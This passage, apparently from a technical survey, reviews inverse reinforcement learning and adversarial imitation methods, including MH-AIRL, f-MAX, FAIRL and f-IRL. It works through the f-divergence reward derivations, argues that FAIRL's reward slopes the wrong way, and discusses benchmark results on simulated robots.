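With four options, the method beats AIRL in every column, although all the learned policies are close to useless on the long-legged ant. With two options, it does worse than AIRL on the ant with the shortened leg. More importantly, Venuto and colleagues ran the old policy in the new environment without retraining it, so the results show how robust the policies are but not whether the rewards transfer.

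MH-AIRL, a hierarchical method by Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, combines options with a task variable. It treats the previous option as part of the state and the choice of the next option as part of the action, and applies AIRL's classifier to these extended states and actions. One information term links the task variable to the whole trajectory, as in PEMIRL, and another links the options to the steps they produce. The demonstrations need no labels for tasks or options.

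Besides testing MH-AIRL without the task variable, Chen, Tamboli and colleagues tested a version that replaced AIRL with GAIL and kept everything else the same. The average return fell from 1531 to 1065 on the ant and from 353 to 212 on the kitchen tasks. AIRL's classifier therefore seems to help imitation in this setting, even if nobody uses the reward afterwards. MH-AIRL also had higher returns than SMILe on all four of their long tasks.

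The transfer experiment for MH-AIRL reuses the learned options. A point agent that had learned to move up, down, left and right in one layout kept these skills in two new layouts, where it learned to reach distant goals much faster than agents without them. But it was trained there on the true reward for reaching the goal, not on a reward learned by MH-AIRL. That learned reward depends on actions and options and has no separate potential term, so AIRL's theory gives no reason to expect it to transfer.

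### Multi-task rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved away from training a classifier against a policy and tests the reward more directly. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) consider a robot that should keep away from a stove only when the stove is hot. They argue that the person's preference for safety stays the same while the importance of distance changes. They ask people which of two situations better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove, and use the answers to learn how the surroundings change that feature's effect. They then learn a reward from the adjusted features and further comparisons.

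In experiments with simulated people, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues measure recovery by checking how often ten held-out rewards rank pairs of states correctly. Their method needed only a tenth of the preference queries to match a multi-task baseline, and was up to 15% more accurate when only 5 to 10 queries were available. The baseline shares a representation between tasks but learns a separate reward for each, so it avoids the averaging that hurt pre-training in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

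In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) measure both recovery and transfer. Their method learns only from recorded data in which each decision is labelled with the agent that made it. It represents the log-odds of every agent's actions as a weighted sum of a few shared functions. If an agent never visits a state, the method can still use other agents' data to estimate its preferences there, provided the shared functions are right. The computationally intensive step of turning behaviour into rewards happens once per shared function instead of once per agent.

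With 128 agents and 500 decisions from each, the learned rewards had correlations of 0.88, 0.53 and 0.78 with the normalized true rewards in a driving task, a navigation task and a simulated recommender system. These figures cover only states the agent itself had never visited. Fitting each agent separately gave correlations of 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18. For the transfer test, Tran and colleagues changed the recommender to show users less of their favourite genre and computed new policies from the learned rewards. Their method earned the highest returns. Its returns stayed roughly flat as agents spent more time in unfamiliar states, while those of two earlier methods fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10% of time spent there.

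These guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the average reward over actions in each state has a known value shared by every agent. Tran and colleagues use this assumption to choose between rewards that explain the same behaviour. If rewards depend only on the state, it implies that all agents have the same reward, so the two-door problem would break it, because some experts want x and others want y. If the known value were zero everywhere and the average gave both actions equal weight, the method would assign 0.5 to R and −0.5 to L for an expert who wants y, and would choose the wrong door after a swap. The recommender experiment is good evidence that sharing data helps with unfamiliar states, but AIRL's original difficulty in separating reward from shaping remains.

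Tran and colleagues did not compare their method with PEMIRL or MH-AIRL, because both need a simulator to practise in.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address that difficulty by varying the dynamics while keeping the expert's reward the same. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then chooses the dynamics that will most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for transfer to any dynamics, with a rate that doesn't depend on how many sets are available. Their experiments needed significantly fewer demonstrations. In the two-door problem, watching the expert again after swapping the doors would be enough. An expert who wants y would now prefer L, so no reward attached only to the doors could explain both sets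 of demonstrations.

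## Replacing the divergence: f-MAX and forward-KL AIRL

AIRL and its multi-task versions push a policy towards the expert's behaviour, and there are many ways to measure the difference between the two. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), who also developed SMILe, ask which measure AIRL uses and what happens if one replaces it. They present f-MAX, an algorithm for minimizing any member of a large family of measures, and forward-KL AIRL (FAIRL), which changes only AIRL's reward formula.

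FAIRL imitated experts about as well as AIRL in its original experiments but did much worse in later ones. One possible reason, illustrated by the two-door problem, is that FAIRL's reward pushes the policy away from the expert when the two are already fairly close. f-MAX also doesn't produce a reward that could train another policy, whichever divergence it minimizes.

### f-divergences

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities. Let u = ρ_E(s, a)/ρ_π(s, a), so that u is 2 for a state-action pair that the expert visits twice as often as the policy. For a convex function F with F(1) = 0, the divergence is the average of F(u) over the policy's own data:

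D_F(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) = E_π[F(u)].

Most papers call this function f, but f already stands for part of AIRL's classifier, so it is written F here. If the policy visits everything the expert does, the average of u over the policy's data is 1. Because F is convex, the average of F(u) is at least F(1), so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the distributions match.

Different choices of F give familiar measures:

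- F(u) = −log u gives reverse KL, from policy to expert, which penalizes the policy for doing what the expert does not.
- F(u) = u log u gives forward KL, from expert to policy, which penalizes it for missing what the expert does.
- F(u) = u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2) gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence (up to a factor of 2), which treats the two distributions symmetrically.

In the two-door problem, a policy that picks a door at random has a reverse KL of 0.120 and a forward KL of 0.111 to the expert. All three measures are zero only when the policy takes door R with probability 0.731, as the expert does. When the policy can copy the expert exactly, the choice of F affects only the path that training takes; otherwise, it can also affect the final policy.

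Nobody knows the densities in a continuous problem, so the algorithm has to estimate the divergence from samples. One can write a convex function as the highest of a set of straight lines,

F(u) = max over t of [tu − F*(t)],

where F* is called the convex conjugate of F. Replacing the number t by a function T(s, a) gives a lower bound on the divergence:

D_F(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) ≥ E_E[T(s, a)] − E_π[F*(T(s, a))].

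The two sides are equal when T = F′(u). The right-hand side contains only averages, which one can estimate from demonstrations and the policy's data. Earlier work used this bound to train image generators. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) independently applied it to imitation in the same year as f-MAX.

### How f-MAX turns a divergence into a reward

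f-MAX alternates between two steps. It first holds the policy fixed and trains T to make the lower bound as high as possible. Then it holds T fixed and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on the reward F*(T(s, a)), which lowers the bound because the policy affects only the second average. The argument requires that all episodes have the same length, or that every step has the same chance of ending the episode. Otherwise a policy could also change its total reward by making episodes longer or shorter.

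When T is optimal, the reward is

F*(F′(u)) = uF′(u) − F(u).

The same kind of network, an ordinary classifier that separates expert data from policy data, can be used for each divergence. It estimates the log density ratio, ℓ = log u = log D − log(1 − D), and each reward is a function of ℓ. The table omits additive constants. Its middle columns give the rewards in the two-door problem for a policy that picks a door at random, where u is 1.462 at y and 0.538 at x. Taking door R earns the same reward as being in y, and taking L the same as being in x.

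| Reward | As a function of ℓ | At y | At x | Once the policy matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (AIRL) | ℓ | 0.380 | −0.620 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon (GAIL), −log(1 − D) | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.901 | 0.430 | 0.693 |
| log D | −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | −0.521 | −1.051 | −0.693 |
| Forward KL, from the formula above | e^ℓ | 1.462 | 0.538 | 1 |
| Forward KL, as in FAIRL | −ℓe^ℓ | −0.555 | 0.334 | 0 |

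Ghasemipour and colleagues use log D as GAIL's reward, while other implementations use −log(1 − D). Both rewards have the same equilibrium, but only −log(1 − D) follows from the formula for the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The expert goes to y more often than this policy does, so a useful reward should be higher at y. Every reward in the table except FAIRL's is higher there.

### Why FAIRL's reward points the wrong way

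Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected u, or e^ℓ, as the reward for forward KL. They argue in Appendix E that its average over the policy's data is always 1, so it gives no signal for improving the policy. They chose −u log u as FAIRL's reward because its average over the policy's data equals minus the forward KL, as they show in Appendix F.

Both calculations of the average are correct, but training updates a policy according to how its average reward changes when its behaviour changes and the reward function stays fixed. With the reward u, a random policy in the two-door problem earns (1.462 + 0.538)/2 = 1 per step, as Appendix E predicts. If its probability of taking R rises to 0.6 under the same reward, it earns 1.092, so the reward does provide a training signal towards the expert.

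FAIRL's reward has the opposite problem. The random policy earns −0.111 per step, which is minus the forward KL. If it lowers its probability of R to 0.4, it earns −0.022 on the fixed reward, but the forward KL doubles from 0.111 to 0.225. The expert's policy is an equilibrium, but any deviation from it grows if we keep recalculating the reward and taking small steps without an entropy bonus. The random policy ends up always taking L, while a policy that starts out taking R slightly more often than the expert ends up always taking R.

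The mistake comes from omitting one of the two terms in a derivative. The policy affects the average of −u log u both through how often it visits each state-action pair and through u itself, which has ρ_π in its denominator. Holding the reward fixed removes the second effect. If we include it, the derivative of the forward KL gives the reward u, which was rejected in Appendix E. For reverse KL, the omitted term is a constant, so log u works with or without it.

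Later derivations confirm this. In *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026) derive the exact policy gradient of any f-divergence between the states that an expert and a policy visit. Their formula gives uF′(u) − F(u) as the reward, which is u for forward KL. The gradient that *f-IRL* uses to train a reward contains the same expression. Ke and colleagues had already used the reward u in 2019, for a forward-KL policy in small problems. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026) makes the related point that, in generative models, the true gradient of an f-divergence matches the update from a fixed optimal discriminator only for particular choices of the convex function.

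By this formula, a correct reward never falls as u rises, because the slope of uF′(u) − F(u) is uF″(u), which is never negative for a convex F. Conversely, any smooth reward r(u) that rises with u corresponds to a convex F with F″(u) = r′(u)/u. FAIRL's reward fails this test because it rises until u reaches 1/e, or about 0.37, and then falls. It therefore moves in the right direction only among pairs that the policy visits more than about 2.7 times as often as the expert does.

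Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed the reward's odd shape. They observe that it encourages the policy to visit places where the expert has slightly less density than the policy, and severely penalizes places where the expert has more. They interpret this as the policy covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards, but the calculation above suggests that the policy should stop short of the centre.

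### FAIRL's benchmark scores

Despite this, FAIRL did very well in its original experiments. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained experts on four simulated robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), recorded 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations, and kept every 20th step. They compared AIRL and FAIRL with behavioural cloning and DAgger, the single-task versions of SMILe's baselines. The table gives the average true return over three seeds when the policy takes its most likely action.

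| Demonstrations | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Behavioural cloning | −62 | 82 | 1804 | 1435 |
| 4 | AIRL | 8043 | 6024 | 3979 | 3393 |
| 4 | FAIRL | 7924 | 6607 | 4297 | 3379 |
| 16 | Behavioural cloning | 641 | 258 | 656 | 2543 |
| 16 | AIRL | 8132 | 5811 | 4499 | 3417 |
| 16 | FAIRL | 8275 | 6267 | 4824 | 3429 |
| 32 | Behavioural cloning | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2253 |
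| 32 | AIRL | 8347 | 5984 | 4433 | 3425 |
| 32 | FAIRL | 8302 | 6365 | 4807 | 3428 |
| 32 | DAgger | 8418 | 6978 | 4874 | 3460 |

FAIRL beats AIRL in nine of the twelve comparisons, though often by very little. When the policies sample their actions, FAIRL wins all twelve.

The paper doesn't settle how a reward that pushes away from the expert can produce these scores, but several features of the experiments may have helped. Early in training, most of a policy's behaviour looks nothing like the expert's, so u is close to zero and FAIRL's reward pushes the policy towards the expert. The reward is also positive whenever the policy visits a pair more often than the expert does. In Ant, Walker and Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls, a positive reward encourages the robot to stay upright. This can't explain the HalfCheetah result, because HalfCheetah episodes don't end early.

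For every method, Ghasemipour and colleagues also saved the policy from the point in training where its true return on ten test episodes was highest. This would particularly help a method whose policy approaches the expert and then drifts away. They tuned the reward scale and a penalty on the classifier's gradient separately for each robot and number of demonstrations, trying 16 combinations each time. They tried reward scales from 64 to 256 for FAIRL and from 2 to 16 for AIRL. Because SAC adds an entropy bonus, a larger scale makes a policy less random, which may explain some of FAIRL's lead when actions are sampled from the policies.

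They remark that either version can outperform the other with enough tuning, and they do not claim that FAIRL is better. They had more trouble finding good settings for FAIRL.

Their main conclusion concerns behavioural cloning. One can split the forward KL over state-action pairs into two parts:

KL(ρ_E(s, a) ‖ ρ_π(s, a)) = KL(ρ_E(s) ‖ ρ_π(s)) + E_E[KL(π_E(a|s) ‖ π(a|s))].

Behavioural cloning minimizes only the second part, the difference in actions at states the expert visits. FAIRL was meant to minimize both parts using the same direction of KL. Because it did far better than behavioural cloning, Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage of adversarial methods comes from matching the expert's states.

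This is a plausible explanation, because a policy that makes small mistakes can drift into states where it has no demonstrations to follow. But the experiment doesn't isolate it as cleanly as they suggest, because FAIRL's reward doesn't follow the gradient of forward KL. DAgger offers some independent support, because it trains on the same kind of supervised loss as behavioural cloning, but at states the policy visits, and it did best on all four robots. However, it also had far more data, since the expert labelled 8,000 steps in each of 200 rounds.

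Ghasemipour and colleagues also hypothesised that reverse KL would suit imitation better because it lets a policy concentrate on the expert's most common behaviour. Their results neither support nor refute this.

### Which divergence does AIRL minimize?

Ghasemipour and colleagues derive AIRL as the reverse-KL case of f-MAX. *f-IRL*, published a year later, disputes this in its Appendix B. It also disputes Fu, Luo and Levine's claim that AIRL is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, which minimizes forward KL over whole trajectories. The disagreement is partly about what "AIRL" means.

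The f-MAX derivation assumes an ordinary classifier that can output any probability for any state-action pair. The best such classifier has log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which is the reverse-KL reward. AIRL's classifier also contains the policy's action probability, π(a|s). This does not limit the classifier if f can be any function of state and action, because for any output D one can set f = log D − log(1 − D) + log π. The best classifier then has

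f(s, a) = log(ρ_E(s, a)/ρ_π(s, a)) + log π(a|s) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)).

Equation 38 of *f-IRL* gives f as the ratio multiplied by π, which appears to lack a logarithm, since that product is exp f.

*f-IRL* objects that f now depends on the current policy and so isn't a stationary reward. That is true before equilibrium, but it doesn't affect the divergence. With an unrestricted f and an optimal classifier, the log π terms cancel in the policy's training reward, f − log π, leaving log(ρ_E/ρ_π), so each small policy update follows the gradient of reverse KL. This also applies to AIRL's state-action version, because g(s, a) can already be any function of state and action.

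State-only AIRL restricts f to g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, this form is still flexible enough. Setting h = V and

g(s) = r*(s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s))

gives the best classifier for any policy, so the reverse-KL result still holds. It also shows how far g can be from the true reward during training. With a random policy in the two-door problem, g(y) − g(x) is 2, twice the true difference, and it falls to 1 only as the policy approaches the expert.

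The result fails when the restricted form can't express the best classifier. Suppose both doors lead to the same room, but one takes effort that lowers the reward by 1. The expert takes the easier door with probability 0.731. State-only AIRL has to give both doors the same f, because they share a starting state and a next state. The policy's reward then differs between the doors only through −log π, so the policy learns to choose each door half the time. This policy has a reverse KL of 0.120, while copying the expert would make it zero.

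The same issue arises in recent work on language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that training against an unrestricted classifier would match the full distribution of chosen features under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the classifier in its experiments can test only whether the averages of those features, their squares and their pairwise products match.

*f-IRL* points out that Fu and colleagues' derivation of AIRL from maximum-entropy IRL replaces some importance weights with approximations that are exact only when the policy matches the expert and the classifier is optimal. The two methods are therefore equivalent at the optimum but not before it. Gleave and Toyer's result from the first section is slightly less restrictive because it can hold before the policy matches the expert, but AIRL's training does not guarantee the result's assumptions.

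The rows labelled AIRL in the f-MAX experiments report results from a method that uses an ordinary classifier without π in its formula. *f-IRL* calls this method f-MAX-RKL to avoid confusion. Its scores show how well minimizing reverse KL works for imitation, but they do not test AIRL's reward.

### Why f-MAX keeps no reward

Like GAIL, f-MAX ends with a reward that has the same value for every state and action (see the last column of the rewards table). Changing the divergence changes that value but does not make the reward more useful.

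At the same point, one can still extract f from AIRL's classifier, but f-MAX's ordinary classifier has no such component.

*f-IRL* attributes the difference to the order of optimization. In maximum-entropy IRL the policy depends on the reward, whereas in f-MAX and GAIL the reward depends on the policy, because the classifier is always trained to distinguish the current policy from the expert. Stopping training early would leave some signal in the reward, but that signal would reflect the mistakes of one partly trained policy.

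The f-MAX paper does not train a second policy on a learned reward. It says AIRL's contributions to reward recovery are not directly relevant to its subject, which is how well different methods imitate.

Its final experiments drop actions and demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues write short scripts to generate the states they want a policy to visit, and train the classifier on those states alone. With reverse KL, a point learned to trace a spiral and a figure of eight, and a simulated arm learned to draw a wave on an imaginary cylinder. Another robot learned to push a block around a chosen region of a table. The target need not be achievable. This is a new way to specify behaviour, but it does not determine a policy, since different policies can visit the same states equally often.

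### Which divergence imitates best?

Ke and colleagues make the clearest case for reverse KL with the example of a driver who steers left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half. If the learner can only produce actions spread around a single average, forward KL leads it to cover both routes, and it drives into the obstacle. Reverse KL leads it to pick one route, because it heavily penalizes actions the expert never takes.

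Ke and colleagues tested this on a problem with three actions, in which the expert picks a or b equally often and never picks c. The learner could choose among three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture that could include c. Always choosing a has an infinite forward KL, because it misses b entirely, but a reverse KL of only log 2. The mixture has an infinite reverse KL if it ever picks c. When they calculated the divergences exactly, reverse KL was lowest for a single-action policy, while forward KL and Jensen-Shannon were lowest for the mixture, though the Jensen-Shannon result depended on how the mixture divided its probability.

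Ke and colleagues' evidence from larger problems is weaker. On six simulated robots, a reverse-KL method did better than GAIL on three and about the same on the others. But both methods got stuck until they mixed in the true reward with a weight of 20%. The demonstrations also came from a trained policy that did each task in only one way, so these experiments don't test the argument about the obstacle.

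Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations each, while varying over 50 design choices. FAIRL's reward did much worse than the others in the first round, so they dropped it from the main experiment. It did poorly mostly with off-policy algorithms, which reuse old data. Limiting the size of the reward helped FAIRL significantly, and they suspect that its exponential term causes the poor performance. When the classifier's logit reaches 10, the limit in the f-MAX experiments, FAIRL's reward is about −220,000.

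Among the remaining rewards, AIRL's did best with demonstrations from trained policies, and −log(1 − D) did best with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suggest that Jensen-Shannon works better with human data because it is bounded. Human demonstrators sometimes do things the learner cannot reproduce, such as finishing a task early, and reverse KL can penalize the mismatch without limit. This explanation is tentative because they had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail.

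The study also shows that other factors can easily be mistaken for the effect of a divergence. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, which favours long episodes, while log D is always negative, which favours short ones. In tasks where better behaviour leads to longer episodes, −log(1 − D) had a large advantage that disappeared when the algorithm accounted for what happens after an episode ends. How the algorithm scaled its inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward.

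Orsini and colleagues found that two features specific to AIRL did not improve imitation. Including log π in the classifier significantly reduced performance, mainly with SAC, and the separate potential h made little difference. They point out that Fu and colleagues introduced these features to recover transferable rewards, which the Orsini study did not measure.

Other tests of reverse KL gave mixed results. In *f-IRL*'s experiments, f-MAX-RKL reached 41% to 94% of the expert's return, depending on the robot and the number of demonstrations, and was extremely sensitive to its settings. Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021) trained robots to match hand-designed distributions in *BRAXLINES*, a toolkit that two of f-MAX's three inventors helped to write. They measured the remaining mismatch by energy distance, which compares distances between points from the two distributions with distances within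 each. GAIL's reward left a smaller mismatch than AIRL's on HalfCheetah (0.52 against 1.45) and Ant (0.80 against 2.59), but a larger one on Humanoid (1.79 against 1.12).

More recent work no longer treats a few standard divergences as the only options. *f-GAIL* (2020) learns the divergence along with the policy. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose reward formulas and tested 200 of them on a simple version of the game Space Invaders. The winner was

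r = ½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1),

which stays between 0 and 1. It raised the normalized return by 12.5% over GAIL on that game. On other games, it significantly outperformed the rewards of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL, and on simulated robots it did better on most measures, although AIRL had a slightly higher median. FAIRL did poorly on both sets of tasks.

Chirra and colleagues found that ℓ was often between −1 and 0 while their method and GAIL were training. In this range, FAIRL's reward falls as the policy's behaviour becomes more like the expert's. They attribute FAIRL's failure to its large negative rewards, but a reward that slopes the wrong way could contribute too.

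They also state that their formula doesn't correspond to a valid f-divergence and so lacks theoretical guarantees, which seems too pessimistic. The formula always rises with the density ratio, so it passes the test above and a suitable convex F exists. With an optimal classifier, small policy updates reduce a divergence that has no familiar name.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also uses a bounded reward, to make a language model's answers resemble human demonstrations while an automatic checker verifies that they are correct. The reward is the classifier's probability D, and the paper relates its average to the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, another f-divergence. With the classifier held fixed, the exact reward for that divergence is D². Both D and D² increase with the density ratio, so using D here does not reverse the direction of training.

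## Learning a reward by matching state distributions: f-IRL

f-MAX works with any f-divergence, but its reward is the same everywhere once the policy matches the expert. Tianwei Ni, Harshit Sikchi and colleagues wanted to keep the choice of divergence and also end up with a reusable reward. In *f-IRL*, they compare only the states that the expert and the policy visit, and they use this comparison to adjust a separate reward network.

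f-IRL's rewards can train new policies from scratch. But so can the rewards of maximum-entropy IRL, and the two methods scored about the same when Ni and colleagues retrained policies on them. f-IRL's clearest advantage was in imitating the ant from a single demonstration.

### Optimizing the reward instead of the policy

Let g_θ(s) be a reward network with parameters θ. Each θ has a soft-optimal policy, and that policy has a state marginal ρ_θ(s), the distribution of states it visits with time and actions averaged out. f-IRL looks for the θ that minimizes

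D_F(ρ_E ‖ ρ_θ) = E[F(u(s))], with u(s) = ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s),

where ρ_E is the expert's state marginal and the average is over states drawn from ρ_θ.

The reward determines the policy, so the policy is not a separate variable in this problem. If the search succeeds, the soft-optimal policy for the final reward visits the same states as the expert, so the reward is stationary. One can then keep the reward and discard the policy, whereas users of GAIL and f-MAX keep the policy and discard the reward.

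Gradient descent on θ requires knowing how the state marginal changes with the reward. Take episodes of T steps, leaving out the starting state, which the policy can't control. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the soft-optimal policy produces a trajectory τ with probability

ρ_θ(τ) = p(τ) exp(Σ g_θ(s_t)/α) / Z,

where p(τ) is the product of the environment's own probabilities and α is the weight of the entropy bonus. Let G(τ) = Σ ∇g_θ(s_t) be the gradient of the reward summed along the trajectory. Differentiating the logarithm gives

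∇ log ρ_θ(τ) = (G(τ) − E[G]) / α.

So raising the reward of a state makes a trajectory more likely if it visits that state more often than average. The state marginal is the average number of visits to s, n_τ(s), divided by T, and its gradient is therefore a covariance:

∇ρ_θ(s) = cov(n_τ(s), G(τ)) / (αT).

Finally, the derivative of the divergence with respect to ρ_θ(s) is

h_F(u) = F(u) − uF′(u).

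Multiplying the two derivatives and adding over all states gives the result:

∇D_F = cov(Σ h_F(u(s_t)), Σ ∇g_θ(s_t)) / (αT),

with both sums running along a trajectory and the covariance taken over the policy's trajectories.

The function h_F is f-MAX's reward with the sign reversed, and is unrelated to AIRL's potential h. It equals −u for forward KL, 1 − log u for reverse KL and −log(1 + u) for Jensen-Shannon. Since h_F falls as u rises, a gradient descent step favours trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the policy does.

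Ni and colleagues describe this gradient as exact, but that is true only in deterministic environments, where the trajectory formula holds.

### Starting from zero in the two-door problem

Set g(x) = g(y) = 0 and α = 1. The policy picks a door at random, so u is 1.462 at y and 0.538 at x. If p is the probability of reaching y, the gradient for g(y) is

p(1 − p)[h_F(u(y)) − h_F(u(x))],

and the gradient for g(x) is the same with the opposite sign. The table gives its value at zero reward and also for a bad starting point, where g(y) is 5 below g(x) and the policy reaches y only 0.7% of the time.

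| Divergence | Gradient for g(y), zero reward | Gradient for g(y), bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.231 | −0.724 |
| Reverse KL | −0.250 | −0.040 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.118 | −0.030 |

(The Jensen-Shannon figures would be half as large with the usual scaling of that divergence.)

Every gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises g(y) and lowers g(x). The updates stop when the policy reaches y with probability 0.731. Both ratios are then 1, all three gradients are zero, and g(y) − g(x) is 1, the true difference. The best classifier now outputs one half everywhere, as it does in GAIL, but the reward network retains the earlier updates. If we swap the doors, a new policy trained on g takes L with probability 0.731.

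In deterministic problems with more states, the updates also can't stop before the policy's state distribution matches the expert's if g can take any value at each state and F is strictly convex. A zero gradient would mean that Σ h_F is the same along every possible trajectory, including the expert's. But the expert visits states with high u, where h_F is low, more often than the policy does, so its average Σ h_F is lower unless u is 1 everywhere. The choice of divergence therefore doesn't affect where training ends if the policy can match the expert exactly.

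The choice of divergence can greatly affect how training proceeds. At the bad start, the forward-KL gradient is 18 times as large as the reverse-KL gradient. Forward KL heavily penalizes the policy for rarely visiting room y, where the expert usually goes. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own visits, very few of which are to y.

The divergences also behave differently with little data. Suppose the only demonstration goes through R, so the estimated ρ_E(x) is zero. No finite reward makes the policy avoid x completely, so forward KL and Jensen-Shannon keep widening the reward gap between the rooms in ever smaller steps. The reverse-KL gradient is infinite from the start. In practice, a smooth classifier gives finite ratios, and Ni and colleagues limit the reward network's output to between −10 and 10.

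### The algorithm and its shortcut

In each round, f-IRL

1. trains the policy on the current reward with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and records its trajectories;
2. estimates u at the states in those trajectories;
3. computes the covariance and takes one gradient step on the reward network.

The derivation assumes that the policy in the first step is optimal. Training to optimality in every round would be slow, so Ni and colleagues continue from the previous round's policy, train it with SAC for ten episodes, and keep its old data. To estimate u from demonstrations, they train an ordinary classifier on states and compute D/(1 − D). Unlike AIRL's classifier, it does not contain the reward or a potential.

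The covariance also provides little guidance in high-dimensional environments, where an untrained policy's trajectories are all about equally unlike the expert's and the sum of h_F barely varies between them. Ni and colleagues therefore compute the covariance over an equal mixture of policy and expert trajectories. This biases the gradient, but the bias disappears as the policy approaches the expert. In the two-door problem with the bad start, the mixture changes the reverse-KL gradient from −0.040 to −1.40, and the gradient is still zero when the gap is 1.

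The mixture also makes f-IRL much more like maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose the classifier separates the two groups so well that it gives every expert state the same high ratio and every policy state the same low ratio. The covariance is then proportional to the expert's average G(τ) minus the policy's average G(τ), which is the gradient maximum-entropy IRL uses. The choice of divergence then affects only the length of the step, and this matters little because Ni and colleagues update the reward with Adam, an optimizer that largely cancels out the scale of the gradient.

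All of the robot locomotion experiments below use the mixture, so they are not a test of the exact gradient.

### Writing down a density instead of giving demonstrations

Without the mixture, the gradient depends on the expert only through ρ_E. If we know which states we want an agent to visit, we can specify ρ_E directly. f-IRL then estimates the policy's density from its recorded states and computes the ratio u of the two densities. With reverse KL, the specified density doesn't have to sum to one. A wrong total adds the same constant to every log u, which doesn't change the covariance when all episodes have the same length.

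Ni and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-joint arm. The target distribution for the fingertip was either a Gaussian around one goal or an equal mixture of two Gaussians. The forward-KL version of f-IRL came closest to the target in forward KL, and the Jensen-Shannon version came closest in reverse KL. The other methods converged less steadily, but they were designed for demonstrations, so Ni and colleagues had to reweight the policy's own states to use in place of expert data.

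A reward learned from a density may not express a preference that holds under new conditions. In a square room with a uniform target, the learned reward increased with distance from the agent's starting corner, because distant places need a higher reward to attract as many visits. Suppose we add a third door to the two-door problem, so that two doors lead to x and one leads to y. Equal time in both rooms then requires g(y) − g(x) = log 2. If we lock one of the doors to x and keep the same reward, the agent goes to y two thirds of the time.

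The uniform target was useful for exploration, however. In a 6 × 6 room, a point earned a reward of 1 for crossing to the far corner and 0.1 for reaching either of the two nearer corners. SAC alone always ended up with 0.1. Ni and colleagues used the learned reward g as a shaping potential, adding λ(γg(s′) − g(s)) to the task reward with an adjustable weight λ. This improved SAC's final return on the original task. Maximum-entropy IRL learned a similar reward from the same target.

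### What a state marginal leaves out

Different policies can have the same state marginal. For example, one agent may always visit room x and then room y, while another visits them in the opposite order. If both spend half their time in each room, f-IRL can't distinguish them.

This doesn't matter if the expert is soft-optimal for an undiscounted, state-only reward and the environment is deterministic. The total reward of a trajectory then depends only on how often it visits each state, so the expert is indifferent between the two orders. The state marginal therefore determines the distribution of trajectories, and a policy that matches the marginal also matches the expert's choices. By AIRL's theorem, which f-IRL uses under the same conditions, the learned reward then equals r* plus a constant.

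Like state-only AIRL, f-IRL can't learn how much effort an action takes. If two doors lead to the same room but one takes more effort, every policy has the same state marginal, so the gradient is zero from the start.

### Imitation from one demonstration

The benchmark used four simulated robots. The table gives each method's average true return over three runs, as a fraction of the expert's, after training on one demonstration. Ni and colleagues made the other methods' rewards and classifiers depend only on states, as f-IRL's reward does.

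| Method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| f-IRL, reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| f-IRL, Jensen-Shannon | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-MAX, reverse KL | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

On the first three robots, f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL perform nearly identically, as one might expect given how similar their updates can be. On the ant, forward-KL f-IRL reaches 82% of the expert's return, compared with 54% for maximum-entropy IRL.

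The gap on the ant may partly reflect failed runs. Maximum-entropy IRL's average return there was 3,179 with a standard deviation of 2,721. Two runs at about 4,750 and one near zero would produce those figures. Reverse-KL f-IRL had almost as large a spread, so it probably had a failed run too. With 16 demonstrations, forward-KL f-IRL scored 0.84 and maximum-entropy IRL 0.81. The results suggest that forward KL makes training on the ant more reliable when data are scarce, but three runs are too few to be confident.

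### Retraining policies on the frozen reward

Ni and colleagues then froze the rewards they had learned from one demonstration and trained new SAC policies on them. The f-IRL figures here are averages over its three divergences.

| Reward | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

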